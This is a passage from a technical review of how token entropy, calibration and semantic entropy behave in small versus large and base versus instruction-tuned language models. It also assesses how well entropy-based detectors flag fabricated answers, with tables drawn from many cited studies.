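|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 4.53 | 6.94 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 3.97 | 6.48 |
| Pythia 12B | 4.13 | 6.42 |

The smallest model has the flattest distributions in both columns, but the differences are modest, and the 12-billion-parameter model has a higher overall mean than the 2.8-billion one. Izzo notes that a mistake in setting up the largest Pythia models may have impaired their training. When a model failed to match the counts, it usually gave a flat distribution instead of a sharp wrong one. Many of these contexts occurred only once or twice, so the counts were a poor guide to what could reasonably follow.

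That explanation doesn't apply to common contexts, where large models' distributions could also be flatter than the data. A markup tag reading "type" appeared 18,562 times in the training text, and the tokens after it had an entropy of 5.57 bits, but Pythia 12B's predicted distribution had an entropy of 9.93 bits. Such mismatches were worst for short contexts with many possible continuations, and a wide hidden state evidently didn't prevent them.

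### Signs of uncertainty inside small chat models

Small models may instead represent a question's unfamiliarity internally, with later layers masking that signal. An informal experiment gives this some support. It used two instruction-tuned models of about 1 billion parameters, one from the Llama 3.2 family and one from Qwen 2.5, and compared ordinary questions, such as the freezing point of water at standard pressure, with fictional ones, such as its freezing point on "Planet Xylon".

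The experimenter applied the unembedding to the hidden state after each layer and added up the probabilities of words such as "unknown", "fictional" and "impossible". On fictional questions, the total rose in the middle or later layers, then fell before the output. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and one head in the Llama model attended more strongly to the invented words. Replacing activity in selected heads with activity from a real question reduced the total by about 14% in Llama and 7% in Qwen.

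The experiment is too small to establish that later layers suppress uncertainty. It used few prompts, and its word list included common words such as "made" and "up", which can become likely for other reasons. Some of the reported probability changes were around 0.00001. Applying the unembedding to earlier layers gives only a rough reading, because those layers weren't trained to produce finished predictions.

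More importantly, the total doesn't measure spread. A model certain to reply "unknown" would have the highest possible total but zero entropy, while one that guessed evenly among twelve birth months would have a total of zero but high entropy. A fall in the total could mean the model is less likely to refuse but no more certain of the answer.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) made a better-controlled comparison using 784 questions and three instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. Kazei trained probes on the hidden state just before the first word of the reply to predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. The probes beat predictions based only on the question's wording, topic and expected difficulty by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the margin was within the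 noise, but probes trained on two other sets of questions beat the text-based predictions by 18 to 25 points.

The hidden state often contains a sign that the model is about to refuse, but that sign may not measure missing knowledge. All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. Qwen never refused an obscure question about earlier events, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong.

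Kazei also altered Qwen's hidden state directly. Pushing it in the refusal direction made every reply begin with a refusal phrase, but only about a third of the replies were real refusals. Forcing the same opening words without altering the hidden state worked equally well. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. The signal seems to control how the reply begins rather than the information stored in the model. Kazei found no distinct internal feature for fabrication in Qwen. Fabrication looked more like the normal process of answering, but with the fact missing.

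Model size made little difference in this comparison. The hidden state's advantage in predicting correct answers changed by less than 2 points between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, whereas Llama 3.2 3B's advantage was several times as large as Qwen's on one set of questions and about twice as large on another. Llama 3's developers included a training stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, and the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe no equivalent. Four models are too few to show that this stage caused the difference, but the results give no sign that having fewer parameters makes a model's output reflect its uncertainty less well.

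## How instruction tuning changes the spread, in small models and large

The best-known evidence that later training disturbs a model's probabilities comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI ran GPT-4 on part of MMLU and compared the probability the model gave each answer letter with how often that letter was correct. The base model was well calibrated, but calibration was much worse after post-training, which covers instruction tuning and any further training. The report covers only one model, of undisclosed size, and worse calibration alone doesn't show whether the distributions became sharper or flatter.

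*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) measured the spread directly in base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three multiple-choice tests. Entropy over the answer options was lower in the instruction-tuned version in all nine comparisons. The table gives the MMLU results, with entropy scaled so that an even split scores 1.

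| Model | Entropy, base | Entropy, tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.430 | 0.131 | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.328 | 59.6% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.608 | 0.457 | 64.1% | 68.4% |

With four answer options, Qwen's entropy fell from 0.86 to 0.26 bits after instruction tuning, but its accuracy stayed the same, so the drop is unlikely to reflect new knowledge. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 4.4 to 21.3 percentage points.

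Some of this could come from the chat template, the markup that labels which words are the user's and which are the model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six tuned models on MMLU with and without the template. On average, tuning added 13.1 points of calibration error and the template added another 2.7, so most of the increase came from the training.

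### Adding up the wordings of an answer

Multiple-choice tests supply the possible answers, but on open questions, part of the spread comes from the many ways of writing the same answer. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this part from the rest. They tested base and tuned versions of nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, 18 models in all. Every model answered 3,000 short factual questions from TriviaQA and a similar set called NQ-Open, always choosing the most likely token.

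The commitment step is the point at which a model begins the answer itself. In "The capital of France is Paris", it comes at "Paris". Tuned models asked for a short answer usually give it immediately, so Yeom and colleagues examined the first token. They added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a correct answer:

P_mass(c) = Σ p(v), summed over every token v in S_c.

Here c is the correct answer, and S_c is the set of first tokens of its accepted names, including variants in capitalisation and spacing. S_c usually has 12 to 20 tokens.

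In their main example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115. These and a few rarer correct forms total 0.501. But "Mos", the start of "Moscow", has 0.312, more than any single correct token, so the model begins a wrong answer. About 0.74 bits of the entropy at this step comes from the choice among the three correct openings, which is a choice of wording rather than of building.

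The method is approximate, because "Saint" could also begin "Saint Petersburg" and "C" could begin thousands of words. It also requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it is useful for analysis but can't flag errors while the model is in use.

### Wrong tokens become more probable in large tuned models

Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the model gave the correct first tokens a total probability of at least 0.2. The share of errors that were commitment failures rose with model size, from 16% in the smallest tuned models to 47% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Tuning doesn't explain that rise, since the share was 40% in the base version of the same Llama and 42% in the base 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

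Strict scoring may explain some of it. The tuned Qwen2.5 72B scored only 36% in the paper, while *Know When You're Wrong* reports 54% on TriviaQA for the much smaller Qwen3 4B, though on a different question set. If the scoring rejected some correct answers because their wording wasn't listed, those answers would look like commitment failures, and a more knowledgeable model would have more of them.

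The effect of tuning is clearer in the subset of these errors where the model's first token matched no accepted answer, as with "Mos". The table gives the average probability of that wrong token, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Family and version | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tuned | 0.31 (81) | 0.57 (114) |
| Qwen, base | 0.27 (62) | 0.31 (119) |
| Llama, tuned | 0.33 (84) | 0.49 (170) |
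| Llama, base | 0.26 (44) | 0.33 (210) |

Between these sizes, the values for the tuned models rise with size, from 0.36 to 0.40 to 0.44 for Qwen and from 0.43 to 0.46 for Llama, while the base models stay near 0.30. Tuning makes little difference at about 1 billion parameters, but at 70 billion it makes the wrong token much more probable. Small tuned models therefore have flatter distributions than large ones here, but size has this effect only in tuned models.

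This subset contains only 81 to 178 cases per tuned model, or 2.9% to 10.2% of that model's errors. It also excludes every question on which the correct tokens had a total probability below 0.2, which would rule out most unfamiliar questions. The remaining errors are mainly on questions whose answers the model partly knew, so they are weak evidence about what happens when it doesn't know the answer.

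The Qwen comparison is also weaker because base Qwen3.5 models often began with a line break instead of an answer, and they got only 1% to 3% of the questions right. The three middle sizes supplied only 9 to 34 cases each. The contrast between base and tuned models therefore depends mostly on Llama and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

### Two ways to pick the wrong token

A wrong token can be the most probable one because the correct answer's probability is divided among several spellings, as in the Saint Basil's example. It can also be more probable than the correct answer when almost all of the correct probability is on one spelling. Yeom and colleagues distinguish these cases with two ratios. The first is the share of the correct probability held by the most probable correct token (0.49 for Saint Basil's), and the second is the wrong token's probability divided by the total correct probability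 (0.62).

| Model | Share held by likeliest correct token | Wrong token relative to correct total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Llama 1B, tuned | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| Llama 70B, base | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Llama 70B, tuned | 0.99 | 1.45 |
| Qwen 72B, base | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 72B, tuned | 1.00 | 1.65 |

These figures are medians. In small and base models, the probability of the correct answer is often split among several spellings, and a wrong token ranks first by a small margin. In large tuned models, this split almost disappears, and the wrong token is more probable than all the correct spellings combined. Some of the entropy in a small model's answer therefore reflects uncertainty about spelling. Tuning removes this uncertainty in large models without making the answer correct.

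The paper's abstract gives more weight to the splitting of probability among correct tokens than its results support. In the tuned Qwen3.5 9B, the most likely correct token had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in correct answers. But the total probability on all correct tokens differed by about as much, at about 0.26 and 0.79, so the failures mostly had less total probability on the right answer.

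Grouping similar tokens before choosing one also corrected only 5.7% of these failures in the base Llama 70B, 6.7% in the base Qwen 72B, and about 2% in their tuned versions.

### Spread at the second token

In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token fits the correct answer and the error comes later. For example, a model might write "Adam Lambert" when the answer is Adam Smith. The choice between the two names comes at the second token, where Yeom and colleagues measured the entropy. For each model listed, the table covers roughly 100 to 330 cases like this, in which the second token no longer fits any accepted answer. The entropies are probably in nats.

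| Model | Entropy, base | Entropy, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B | 2.94 | 3.19 |
| Qwen 72B | 2.04 | 0.43 |
| Llama 1B | 3.67 | 2.36 |
| Llama 8B | 2.43 | 1.32 |
| Llama 70B | 2.07 | 0.59 |

These figures are some of the most direct support for the claim that small models have flatter probability distributions when they are wrong. The gap between small and large models exists before tuning, and tuning widens it. In Llama, for example, the 1-billion-parameter base model has 1.8 times the entropy of the 70-billion-parameter base model, and the tuned 1-billion-parameter model has 4 times the entropy of the tuned 70-billion-parameter model. However, the figures for each model cover only its own errors, so the small and large models are not compared on the same questions.

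When the first two tokens of a wrong answer both fit an accepted answer, the largest tuned models had entropies of only 0.05 and 0.10. The paper's example is "George Washington Carver" in place of "George Washington". But under the paper's scoring, any reply that contains an accepted answer is correct, so this one would not have been marked wrong. Some of these very confident errors may be correct answers that were mismarked.

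### A report of almost no entropy in small models

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports the opposite finding mentioned earlier, with entropies below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 tests. The models had about 1 billion parameters or fewer and answered five sets of yes-or-no, two-way and four-way questions. Mudgal concludes that token entropy is useless as a warning at this scale, but that repeated sampling still reveals doubt because the answers vary.

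One example shows why these two findings conflict. Qwen2.5 0.5B was asked to choose the ending of a passage and answered D, but the correct answer was B. The reported token entropy was 0.000 bits. Five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.92 bits over the answers.

Mudgal explains that small models write short replies, often two to five tokens, and give each token a probability above 0.999. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it:

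p(reply) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w₅ | w₁ … w₄) > 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995.

Nearly every sample should then be the same reply. To get four different answers from five samples, at least three samples must differ from the most likely reply. The probability of that is at most about 10 × 0.005³, or roughly one in a million.

The study used top-p sampling with a p of 0.95, so a token with a probability of 0.999 would be the only one kept, and all five samples would be identical. The temperature of 0.7 would sharpen the distribution further. The reported token entropy and samples therefore can't both describe the same distribution.

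Averaging doesn't resolve the conflict. If a model had 1.92 bits of entropy at the answer letter and none elsewhere, the mean would be 0.38 bits over a five-token reply and 0.015 bits over the maximum of 128 tokens. Even the lower figure is above the study's threshold. Mudgal calculated entropy from only the 20 most likely tokens, but that doesn't explain the conflict either, since 20 tokens are more than enough to cover four letters.

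A more likely explanation is that the program measured entropy at a different position from the one where the answers varied. It may have read the probabilities at the token after the letter, such as an end-of-reply marker, which usually has a probability close to 1. Or the entropies and the samples may have come from runs with different prompts or settings. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

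Other results also suggest problems with how the program read the models' replies. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0% on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, where guessing should score about 50%. Someone guessing at random would get all 20 questions wrong about once in a million attempts.

Each test used only 20 to 50 questions, and Mudgal describes the study as exploratory. The 35 tests also overlap, because the seven pairings of a small model with a larger one use only four different small models. That leaves 20 distinct combinations of small model and question set. The same SmolLM2 model with 360 million parameters scored 70% on WinoGrande in one pairing and 40% in another.

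The results for Gemma 3 1B are consistent. Its token entropy was near zero, and its repeated samples agreed even when they were wrong. A small model's token probabilities can evidently be concentrated even when its answer is wrong. The contradiction concerns models such as Qwen2.5 0.5B, whose samples varied.

Yeom and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 1B, and their results are hard to reconcile with near-zero entropy. In the 84 cases where the tuned version began with a wrong token, that token's average probability was 0.33. Entropy can't be lower than the surprisal of the likeliest token, so the entropy in those cases averaged at least 1.6 bits. Even if the model had been completely certain on every other question, its average entropy over all 3,000 would have been at least about 0.045 bits.

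### Small models writing longer answers

Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, recorded the entropy of every token that four small tuned models wrote in answer to the 790 questions in their version of TruthfulQA. The models always chose the likeliest token. The table gives the average entropy over whole replies and over the first and last fifths. (The paper doesn't state whether these are bits or nats.)

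| Model | Tokens per reply | Whole reply | First fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 360 | 0.570 | 0.865 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 133 | 0.678 | 0.508 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 26 | 0.124 | 0.528 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 431 | 0.374 | 0.245 | 0.500 |

Even the lowest average is more than ten times Mudgal's threshold of 0.01 bits. Two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, appear in both studies, but the tasks are very different. A long reply can be worded in many ways, so Gemma could put nearly all its probability on one letter in one test and still spread it across many words in another.

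The average top-token probability ranged from 0.81 in Gemma to 0.97 in the DeepSeek model, so models of similar size can differ greatly. The ranking also depends on which part of the reply is measured. The DeepSeek model seems by far the most certain over whole replies, but in the first fifth, where a short reply's answer is likely to be determined, its entropy is slightly higher than Gemma's and more than twice Qwen's.

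Adeseye and colleagues sort the models into "deterministic", "exploratory" and "balanced" types and link these to truthfulness. Four models that differ in family, training and reply length are too few to support such a link. The study also includes no larger models, so it can't show whether these entropies are high or low for models of this size.

### Comparing sizes within and across families

Other recent comparisons of tuned models report confidence or calibration error instead of entropy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on MMLU. The figures below for tuned models were obtained using the chat template.

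| Model | Calibration error, base (points) | Calibration error, tuned (points) | Wrong answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 16.7 | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 10.9 | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.2 | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 13.7 | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 42.1 | 41.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 24.5 | 25.5% |

The smaller tuned model has the larger calibration error in every family, but the last column suggests that its distribution is no sharper than the larger model's. If a model gave every answer it chose a probability of 1, its calibration error would equal its error rate. The two values are very close for both Gemma models. These models seem to be about equally certain, but the smaller one is wrong more often.

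For a model that is overconfident throughout, accuracy plus calibration error gives its average confidence. That works out at about 86% for Llama 8B and 90% for Llama 70B, so the larger model is somewhat sharper. (This assumes that the paper scored only the chosen answer. Its text describes scoring all four options, but a fully certain model's calibration error would then be only half its error rate, which doesn't fit the Gemma figures.)

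The same sum, applied to the TriviaQA results in *Know When You're Wrong*, gives an average confidence of about 80% for Qwen3 4B and 91% for Qwen3 30B, with accuracies of 54% and 73%. The smaller Qwen model again has lower confidence, but the gap in confidence is smaller than the gap in accuracy. Gemma 3 4B has an average confidence of about 94%, higher than that of the much larger Qwen3 30B, but answers only 53% of the questions correctly.

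Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, found a similar trend across 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Larger tuned models tended to give their chosen option a probability closer to 1. The illustrations come from a test of whether sentences are grammatical, and some of the larger models' extra confidence may be justified by higher accuracy.

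Repeated sampling gives similar evidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compares two Qwen2.5 models, measuring confidence by how much their repeated answers agree. On one set of questions, the 72-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter model (38.7% versus 21.4%) but worse calibrated. If both were overconfident, the larger model's answers must have agreed with one another much more often. When the models instead stated their confidence in words or numbers, the smaller one was worse calibrated.

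A model's stated confidence is poor evidence of its token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between the two on individual questions. This limits the relevance of *Blind Spots* (2026), in which Qwen3.5 9B overestimated its chance of completing computer tasks by 38 points and the much larger GLM-5.2 by 13. Tmax-9B, another 9-billion-parameter model, overestimated by 22 points, so size alone doesn't account for the difference.

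The variation between families also appears in *TCMQA* (2026), a test of traditional Chinese medicine knowledge. *TCMQA* measures how much higher a model's confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. The difference was 9.5 for Qwen2.5 14B but only 3.1 for Qwen3.5 9B, although their accuracy was similar. It was below 1 for both Gemma 3 1B and OLMo 2 13B, despite their difference in size.

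## How well entropy detects fabricated answers

How well an entropy-based detector works depends on which tokens it measures, how it combines their entropies and where the threshold lies.

### Building a detector

The tokens that state the fact are usually the most informative. In "The painter was born in Uppsala", doubt about the birthplace should appear at "Uppsala". Uncertainty measured on the question's tokens is a poor substitute. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model could answer a question before it wrote anything, which would save the computation needed to generate a reply. On TriviaQA, entropy and perplexity measured on the question alone had AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.62 for Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

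Averaging entropy over a long answer can hide one uncertain name. Suppose a model writes two biographies of 100 tokens each. In the first, it invents a name at a token with 4 bits of entropy, and the other 99 tokens have 0.2 bits each, so the mean is about 0.24 bits. The second is accurate but has 0.25 bits at every token, so its higher mean makes it look more suspect.

Taking the maximum corrects this, since the two biographies then score 4 and 0.25 bits. But harmless choices, such as how to begin a new sentence, can also raise the maximum, and a longer text has more of them. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) describes a similar measure, minimum token probability, the lowest probability among the tokens the model chose. It requires only the chosen tokens' probabilities.

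Experimenters usually set the entropy threshold using answers already marked right or wrong. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong answers but also flags more right ones. AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that experimenters have found a good threshold.

### Detection from a single answer

For short factual answers, the first meaningful token is often enough. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, had three instruction-tuned models answer 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, always choosing the likeliest token. They skipped spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", took the 100 most probable tokens at the next position and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. First-token confidence is then

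1 − H / log₂ 100,

where H is the entropy of those 100 probabilities in bits. An entropy of 2 bits gives a confidence of 0.70.

They compared this with semantic agreement, the share of ten more sampled answers that mean the same as the original, and with the model's stated numerical confidence. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Questions and model | First-token confidence | Semantic agreement | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
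|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 | 27% |
| PopQA, Mistral 7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 | 25% |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 | 19% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 | 64% |
| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 | 62% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 | 52% |

These are good scores for a measure that takes so little compute. Entropy's lead over semantic agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six rows, so it is fairer to call the two comparable, though semantic agreement takes more compute. Combining them raised AUROC by just 0.021 on average, which suggests that they mostly detect the same uncertainty. The results also show that entropy can still help find errors after instruction tuning, even though tuning often sharpens the distribution.

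Entropy at the first token won't reveal errors that begin later, such as "Adam Lambert" in place of "Adam Smith". In longer text, a fabrication can start at any token.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied this using RAGTruth, a collection of model-written responses in which annotators marked the fabricated passages. They measured entropy at each marked token for Mistral 7B and for Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Entropy at the first token of a fabricated passage had an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models, while entropy at later tokens had an AUROC barely above 0.5. The earlier example of "Alfred Russel Wallace" follows the same pattern. The typical fabricated passage was six to eight tokens long, so averaging entropy over it would mix one informative token with several that provide almost no information.

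The scores were similar at 7 and 70 billion parameters, so they don't suggest that entropy works better in small models. However, RAGTruth's tasks supply the model with source material, so many of these fabrications are misreadings or unsupported additions rather than the result of facts missing from the model's memory. Detectability also varied greatly between responses.

This result is harder to use than to measure because nobody knows in advance where a fabrication begins. Suppose a threshold catches 70% of first fabricated tokens and flags 25% of accurate tokens, which is about what an AUROC of 0.8 allows. A 200-token answer with one invented name would have about 50 false flags.

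For longer answers, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the mean and the maximum. They first collect token entropies from a set of reference answers. F(h) is the share of those tokens with an entropy of h or less. Their Calibrated Entropy Score is

√(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy)).

In the two-biography example, suppose 70% of reference tokens have an entropy of 0.24 bits or less, 71% have 0.25 or less, and 98% have 4 or less. The biography with the invented name scores √(0.70 × 0.98) = 0.83 and the accurate one scores 0.71, so the ranking is now correct.

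Villani and colleagues tested the score on ten models and eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each combination. On Llama 3 8B, its AUROC was 0.72 for TriviaQA, 0.57 for NQ-Open and 0.79 for a set of arithmetic word problems. Plain perplexity did almost as well. For Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the two measures differed by at most about 0.02 on every set of questions. The researchers used the same answers to build the reference and to test the score.

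The distributions of entropies from right and wrong answers differed in all 80 combinations, even after the researchers removed the difference in means. The differences were small, and much of this extra information evidently helps little in ranking individual answers. The score is also less reliable for answers shorter than about ten tokens, which include most replies to trivia questions.

If nobody has marked which answers are wrong, the reference can include them. Ignoring sampling error, if wrong answers shift the pooled distribution by at most 10 percentage points at any entropy, F is off by at most 0.10. This bound is of little use for a small model that gets most questions wrong. In practice, references with and without the wrong answers gave nearly identical AUROCs.

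### Semantic entropy

Token entropy counts different wordings as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy, which combines the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing before calculating entropy. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three answers is 1.36 bits. Combining the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a semantic entropy of 0.47 bits. If the second answer were "Rome", all three would have different meanings and the semantic entropy would be 1.36 bits.

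The method has three steps:

1. The model generates several answers to the same question.
2. A smaller language model compares the answers and groups two together if each implies the other.
3. The program adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy over the groups. Many later versions simply count the answers in each group.

Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one. Grouping them can take up to 45 comparisons, although these need little compute. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 cases by hand and found that their grouping method was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA. A small sample can also miss a rare alternative. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, ten samples will all agree in 35% of cases, and the estimated semantic entropy will then be zero.

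In the original tests, on Meta's OPT models, semantic entropy predicted errors better than ordinary entropy, and its advantage grew with model size. Later results are mixed. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on the same answers from four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Perplexity had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 25 of 30 combinations of model and task type. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found that semantic entropy did better than perplexity on TriviaQA with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) also found that semantic entropy did better.

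| Source | Model | Questions | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Average of several sets | 0.712 | 0.660 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of several sets | 0.760 | 0.625 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 14B | Average of several sets | 0.672 | 0.587 |
| Villani and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.727 | 0.703 |
| Villani and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | TriviaQA | 0.622 | 0.555 |
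| Janiak and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.789 | 0.832 |
| Janiak and colleagues | Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.627 | 0.707 |
| Phillips and colleagues | Average of four | TriviaQA | 0.646 | 0.826 |

(Phillips and colleagues used average surprisal, which ranks answers in the same order as perplexity.)

Differences in set-up probably explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues drew five samples per question, half as many as Janiak and colleagues. The format of the answers also matters. When Janiak and colleagues put five example answers in the prompt, perplexity's average AUROC for Llama rose from 0.725 to 0.784, slightly above semantic entropy's 0.773. Examples encourage a model to answer in a consistent style, which reduces its uncertainty about wording, the kind that semantic entropy filters out. With Mistral, though, semantic entropy stayed well ahead of perplexity.

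Li and colleagues' lowest scores call for some caution. None of the several hundred AUROCs in their main results is below 0.5, although many are very close to it. Chance alone should have put some below 0.5, so the benchmark may have reversed the scores of detectors that ranked answers the wrong way round.

Semantic entropy also fails when all the sampled answers fall into one group. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models and Llama 3.3 70B on seven sets of questions. All the samples formed a single group for 39% to 99% of wrong answers, depending on the question set. Some of these were consistent errors, which the next section covers, but the grouping method also contributed. It used a numerical measure of similarity, which can treat two dates or amounts as the same when only one digit differs. When GPT-5.4 read amounts from handwritten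 cheques, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as it would if every set of answers had formed one group. A version that used degrees of similarity instead of groups reached 0.774.

Detectors trained on a model's internal activity often do better than perplexity or semantic entropy. In Li and colleagues' question-answering tests, one such detector had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81, compared with 0.67 to 0.76 for perplexity. Phillips and colleagues found that a trained probe beat semantic entropy on Qwen3 4B (0.888 versus 0.844) but not on Llama 3.2 3B (0.813 versus 0.884). Unlike entropy, these detectors need access to the model's internal activity and labelled answers for training.

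### How grading changes the scores

A detector's AUROC depends on which answers the experimenter counts as wrong. Many studies have used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "George Orwell" and a model replies, "The novel was written by the English author George Orwell in the late 1940s". Only 2 of its 14 words match, so its ROUGE score is 0.25. With the common threshold of 0.3, this correct reply counts as a fabrication.

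ROUGE tends to mark long answers wrong, so a detector that gives long answers higher scores will appear to find errors. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that random grading mistakes only push AUROC towards 0.5, whereas mistakes correlated with the detector's score can favour one detector over another. They compared seven grading methods on four models and four sets of questions. Answer length alone was a competitive detector under ROUGE and similar methods, but came last when another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

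Changing how answers are graded can reverse the ranking of detection methods. For Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, Janiak and colleagues found that perplexity scored 0.852 and semantic entropy 0.836 when they used ROUGE to identify wrong answers. When they used a language model instead, perplexity scored 0.584 and semantic entropy 0.729. In a check of 200 answers, the language model's grades matched human grades far more often than ROUGE's did.

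Semantic entropy's scores generally varied less than perplexity's, which makes its lead in that study more credible. Language-model judges also make mistakes, and Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that using a Qwen model to grade all three of their models might bias the results for Qwen.

### False alarms

In open-ended writing, high entropy often reflects the model's freedom to choose among many acceptable continuations. In Li and colleagues' tests, perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.64 on summaries of news articles, well below its scores for the same models on questions. Residual entropy, described earlier, is one attempt to correct for this freedom.

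Some questions also have several right answers. One question in Pawar and colleagues' tests is how many jury members there are in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A well-informed model could give each of these a probability of 0.25. Its semantic entropy would then be 2 bits, the same as for a model guessing evenly among four wrong numbers. Grouping the answers by meaning doesn't lower the entropy, because they differ in meaning.

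Conversely, entropy can be high for correct answers in languages with many word forms. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) report in *CrossHallu* that token probabilities are systematically lower and more spread out in Arabic than in English, and attribute this to the complexity of Arabic word forms. If a model puts all its probability on one word but splits it evenly among three forms of that word, the entropy is 1.58 bits even though all three forms give the same answer. Grouping by meaning should help here, but a threshold chosen on English text could flag too many correct Arabic answers.

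### How often the model is wrong

The usefulness of a warning depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. This single threshold corresponds to an AUROC of 0.8, similar to the results for short factual questions. The table shows what the detector would flag among 1,000 answers from a model that is rarely wrong and 1,000 from a small model that is usually wrong on hard trivia.

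| | 10% of answers wrong | 90% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 80 | 720 |
| Right answers flagged | 180 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 97% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 3% | 69% |

The detector separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both columns. Its flags look far more trustworthy for the weaker model only because 90% of that model's answers are wrong. The weaker model's unflagged answers are a bigger problem, since more than two-thirds of them are wrong. For the stronger model, most flags are false alarms, but an unflagged answer is very likely to be right.

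Real small models can come close to the second column. Qwen2.5 7B got 81% of the PopQA questions wrong in Gabriel and Wang's experiment. With the same detection rates, 94% of flags would be correct, but about half of the unflagged answers would still be wrong. A report that high entropy nearly always means an error in a small model may therefore reflect the model's low accuracy more than how well entropy detects its errors.

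### Moving a detector to another model, subject or language

A fixed entropy threshold is unlikely to suit models of different sizes. The average entropy at a wrong second token was 2.36 in the tuned Llama 1B and 0.59 in the tuned Llama 70B (see the previous section). A threshold of 1 might catch many of the small model's errors and miss most of the large one's, even if entropy has a good AUROC within each model.

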